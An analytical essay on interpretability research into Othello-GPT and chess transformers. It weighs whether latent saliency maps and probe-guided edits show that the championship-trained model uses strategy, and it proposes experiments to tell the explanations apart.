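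Researchers who examined Othello-GPT's neurons in 2024 concluded that it probably computes the board with many small rules, a "bag of heuristics", though they could not rule out that it also uses a single general procedure. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule applies only to that part of the board and is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct it.

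Some neurons in Othello-GPT respond to arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. This fits the idea that the model uses the board. However, if flipping a disc makes a move disappear, that doesn't show whether the model applies a general rule of outflanking or a rule that works only for that move. An accurate saliency map in one corner is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles another corner.

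### A contrary result from chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, were much more sceptical about chess models. They trained 24 models on lists of chess moves and found that in most of them the board state read by a probe had no causal role in predicting the next move.

The main test used an opponent that chose, at each turn, the legal move that made the probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the model relied on that reading, it should soon have made an illegal move. A model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 54.1% of games against this opponent, compared with 67.3% against one that played random legal moves. The rate was 97.2% against an opponent that searched directly for positions where an illegal reply was likely, so the model had plenty of weaknesses to find.

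Two further checks supported the same conclusion. If the model had made an illegal move because it represented the board incorrectly, the move should have been legal on the board the probe decoded. This was true of only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves in the models trained on the three largest datasets. Balogh and Jelasity also found that the gradients of the probe's loss and the move prediction's loss were almost at right angles, so a small change to the activation that affected one loss would hardly affect the other.

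All these probes read only the last layer. In Othello-GPT, too, the board is easy to read in the last two layers, where editing it no longer changes the predicted moves. Balogh and Jelasity's tests could therefore give the same negative result for a chess model that used the board in its middle layers but not in its last. Balogh and Jelasity also did not edit any activations. A closer comparison would be to edit the board in the middle layers of their chess models and check whether the predicted moves became legal on the new board.

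## Why the championship model's maps look different

Nearly all the evidence that edits work in Othello comes from models trained on random legal moves. Li and colleagues also made latent saliency maps for the championship model, using the same gradient edit and the same starting layer, L_s = 4. These maps look quite different from those for the model trained on random moves. The discs that make the predicted move legal usually still score high, but so do many discs elsewhere on the board.

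Li and colleagues think it makes sense that the championship model's maps look different, because expert moves depend on complex features of the whole board. In their view, the synthetic model learned which moves are legal, while the championship model learned which moves are strategically good, and the maps reflect that difference. They take this as a sign that the maps provide useful information about both models.

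### What the inference requires

The argument depends on two conditions that Li and colleagues do not fully spell out. First, a map must show which discs the model uses to predict the move. Second, the edits must work about as well in the championship model as in the synthetic one, because otherwise the extra red tiles could come from faulty edits. If both conditions hold, the championship model uses discs that have nothing to do with legality, and strategy is a natural explanation.

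The championship model's maps could look different because it learned from expert games, which involve strategy, instead of random ones. But it also learned from roughly 180 times fewer games, which could have changed the maps too.

Li and colleagues show only a few example positions for each model. They give no summary statistic, such as how often the highest-scoring disc lies on a line that makes the move legal, so it is hard to know how typical the examples are. The discs that matter for legality do stand out in the maps, which would not happen if the edits added only noise, so the edits must work at least partly.

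### Whether the edits work in the championship model

The probe used to guide the edits is less accurate on the championship model. Between layer 4, where the edits start, and layer 7, its error rate rises from 9.4% to 11.4% on the championship model but falls from 3.4% to 1.7% on the synthetic model. Li and colleagues repeated the probe experiments 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviations were at most 0.1 percentage points, so random variation in probe training cannot explain the gap.

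A less accurate probe is more likely to steer the edit in a direction that also changes other tiles. And if the probe misclassifies a white disc as black, an edit meant to turn that disc black will change almost nothing, so the disc will score about 0 even if the move depends on it.

Li and colleagues report no edit test on the championship model that could show how serious these problems are. When their appendices name the model used in an edit test, it is the synthetic one. The README of their code repository, likenneth's *Othello World*, describes notebooks that let users choose which model to edit but gives no results. Later researchers have also mostly worked with random games. Nanda used the synthetic model, and *From States to Dynamics*, a November 2026 paper on how Othello-GPT responds to rule violations, studies the model trained on 20 million random games.

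Li and colleagues did compare the two models by plotting the probes' weights, with one point per tile. For both trained models, the points resemble the board's grid somewhat more clearly than they do for a network with random weights. This shows that the probes represent neighbouring tiles in related ways, but an edit test is still needed to show whether changing a tile changes the predicted move.

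### Explanations that do not need whole-board strategy

Li and colleagues do not discuss other reasons for the spread of high scores. The explanations below follow from how the scoring works, not from any published analysis of the championship maps.

The simplest explanation is that edits to the championship model are noisier. Each disc's score would then combine the real effect of flipping it with the side effects of the edit. Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang found in *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks* that maps of a model trained on random games differed noticeably in quality depending on which layer they edited, even between layers where the probes were about equally accurate. A messy map may therefore reflect how the researchers made the edit rather than what the model uses.

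The championship model also gives its predicted move a higher probability, which can fall further when an edit is faulty. With 8 legal moves, the synthetic model gives each a probability of about 0.125, whereas a model of expert play might give a single move 0.5. Suppose a faulty edit lowers the predicted move's logit by 0.5 and leaves the other logits unchanged. A probability of 0.125 falls to 0.080, while a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.378. The resulting scores are 0.045 in the synthetic model and 0.122 in the championship model.

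This cannot by itself give an irrelevant disc a higher saliency than an essential one on the same map, because flipping the essential disc would lower the move's probability from 0.5 to almost zero. But it could make the championship maps look busier if both sets of maps use the same colour scale.

Competition between moves could have a larger effect. Corners are valuable because discs there can't be flipped. Suppose the model gives its top move a probability of 0.6, and flipping a distant disc makes a corner move legal. If the corner move gets half of the total probability and the other moves shrink in proportion, the top move falls to 0.3 and the distant disc scores 0.3. In the synthetic model, adding a ninth legal move would lower each move's probability only from 0.125 to 0.111, for a score of 0.014.

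The distant disc's high score would reflect some strategic knowledge, since the model must have learned that experts take corners. But it would not show that the model used that disc to predict the original move.

### Tests of the two models without edits

The championship model may also lack a consistent representation of the board for the edits to change. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested the two trained models that Li and colleagues released. The tests used only the models' predictions, so inaccurate probes cannot explain the results.

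Their compression test uses two different games that lead to the same board. Because the boards match, the same continuations should be legal after both games. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the model's predictions after one game, then checked whether the model gave every move in them a probability above 0.01 after the other game. If even one move didn't meet that threshold, the pair failed.

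The distinction test uses two different boards and the continuations that are legal from the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts from only the first board. Precision is the share of the continuations the model accepts from only the first board that are actually legal only there. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
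|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The championship model did no better than an untrained network at recognising that two games had reached the same board.

In a third test, the model played out games by choosing its most probable move each time, but the researchers sometimes replaced its choice with another legal move, which they called a detour. A random detour could be any legal move, while an adversarial detour was the legal move the model ranked lowest. The table shows the share of games with no illegal moves.

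| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship, random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Championship, adversarial | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic, random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic, adversarial | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The drop at 1% is steeper than it looks. In a 60-move game, a 1% chance of a random detour at each move leaves about 55% of games with no detour. If all of those stayed legal, as the games in the 0% column did, only about a quarter of the games with a detour stayed legal.

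These results weaken the strategic interpretation of the maps. A latent saliency map treats "the disc on D4 is white" as a single fact that the model represents and uses. But the championship model's predictions depend on the moves that led to the board position as well as on the position itself. An edit that changes the probe's reading of D4 may also disturb information about those moves, which could affect predictions for reasons unrelated to strategy.

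The results don't refute the strategic reading, partly because the tests did not measure strategy. A model could learn that experts like corners and still fail to track which discs have flipped. The tests also differed from the expert play the model had learned. Vafa and colleagues drew the boards for the compression and distinction tests from random games, and detours lead to positions that experts would rarely reach. The model may represent the board more consistently in expert games.

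The 0.01 threshold also suits the synthetic model better. In the games Nanda examined, the synthetic model gave legal moves probabilities of around 0.135 and illegal moves around 0.00002, so the threshold separates them easily. A model of expert play may give a legal but bad move a probability below 0.01, and small differences between two games can then push a move across the threshold.

Vafa and colleagues report results at other thresholds only for models that they trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. For one of these models, trained on shortest routes, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.000001 raised the compression score from 0.08 to 0.70. The detour test in Othello doesn't depend on a threshold because it uses only the model's top-ranked move, and the championship model failed that test too.

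### The number of games or the kind of games

Nanda also thought the championship model seemed to have a much worse representation of the board. He pointed out that representing the board takes up about 128 of the activation's 512 dimensions, and that crude rules of thumb would need less capacity and work reasonably well. Training may be less likely to produce a full board representation when the model has few games to learn from or has to predict something other than which moves are legal.

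The taxi models suggest that the kind of data matters. Vafa and colleagues trained one on 2.9 million shortest routes and a second on 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic. The second had over ten times as many routes but scored lower on compression (0.05 compared with 0.10) and only slightly higher on distinction recall (0.24 compared with 0.20). A third model, trained on 91 million random routes, scored 0.50 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall. Random routes probably helped because they include many turns that a sensible driver would never take, just as random Othello games include many moves that an expert would avoid.

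The chess model in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) seems to be a counterexample. It learned from 16 million human games, predicts legal moves 99.8% of the time, and has activations from which a linear probe can read the board. A model can therefore learn to encode the board from human games if there are enough of them. However, the taxi models' predictions were also almost all valid, and probes could read the current location more than 90% of the time, yet those models did poorly on compression. The chess results do not show whether the chess model would pass the compression test.

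### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct way to separate the effect of the number of games from the effect of the kind of games would be to train another Othello-GPT on about 112,000 random games and make its saliency maps. If high scores spread across the board in those maps too, strategy would not be needed to explain the spread. If high scores stayed on the discs that determine whether a move is legal, strategy would become a much more plausible explanation.

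An edit test on the championship model would need a different measure of success from the one Li and colleagues used on the synthetic model. They compared the top-ranked moves with the full set of legal moves, but a model of expert play may rank a terrible legal move below an illegal one even without an edit. Chiu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing logits. They took an unfinished game with two possible next moves, ran the model on the game with one of them added, and edited the activation to represent the board the other move would have produced. They then compared the resulting logits with those the model gave when the game included the other move instead.

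This measure would work for the championship model because it compares the edited predictions with the model's own normal predictions, including any strategic preferences. The model's poor compression score complicates the comparison, because if two games that reach the same board already lead to different predictions, even a perfect edit of the board would not make the predictions match exactly. Researchers would need to measure that difference first and use it as the standard for judging the edit. Such tests could also be used beyond models of random play. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* also goes from reading the board to editing it, in a chess model that estimates the players' skill as well.

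Control edits could show how much of a map is noise. For each disc, researchers would move the activation the same distance as in the real edit, but in a random direction, and record how the move's probability changed. If discs unrelated to legality scored no higher than the random edits, their red tiles would mean little. If they scored much higher, noise of this kind could not explain the scores, but side effects on other tiles still could, because a random edit is unlikely to change any tile's representation as strongly as a real edit does.

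Another test, which needs no edits, would compare the championship model's predictions on different boards with the same legal moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that Othello models fine-tuned on small artificial datasets tended to generalise according to which next moves were legal instead of according to the full board. But two boards with the same legal moves can call for different strategic choices. If the championship model's predictions differed more between such boards than between two games leading to the same board, the model would have to be using information beyond legality.

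Li and colleagues propose comparing their maps with ordinary saliency maps of an Othello program that receives the actual board as input. Flipping a disc in that input changes exactly one tile and requires no probe or edit to the activations. If the same distant discs mattered to both systems when they chose the same move, it would be hard to dismiss those discs' saliency in the championship maps as noise. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because a strong program may choose a move for different reasons than the human experts whose games the championship model learned to predict.
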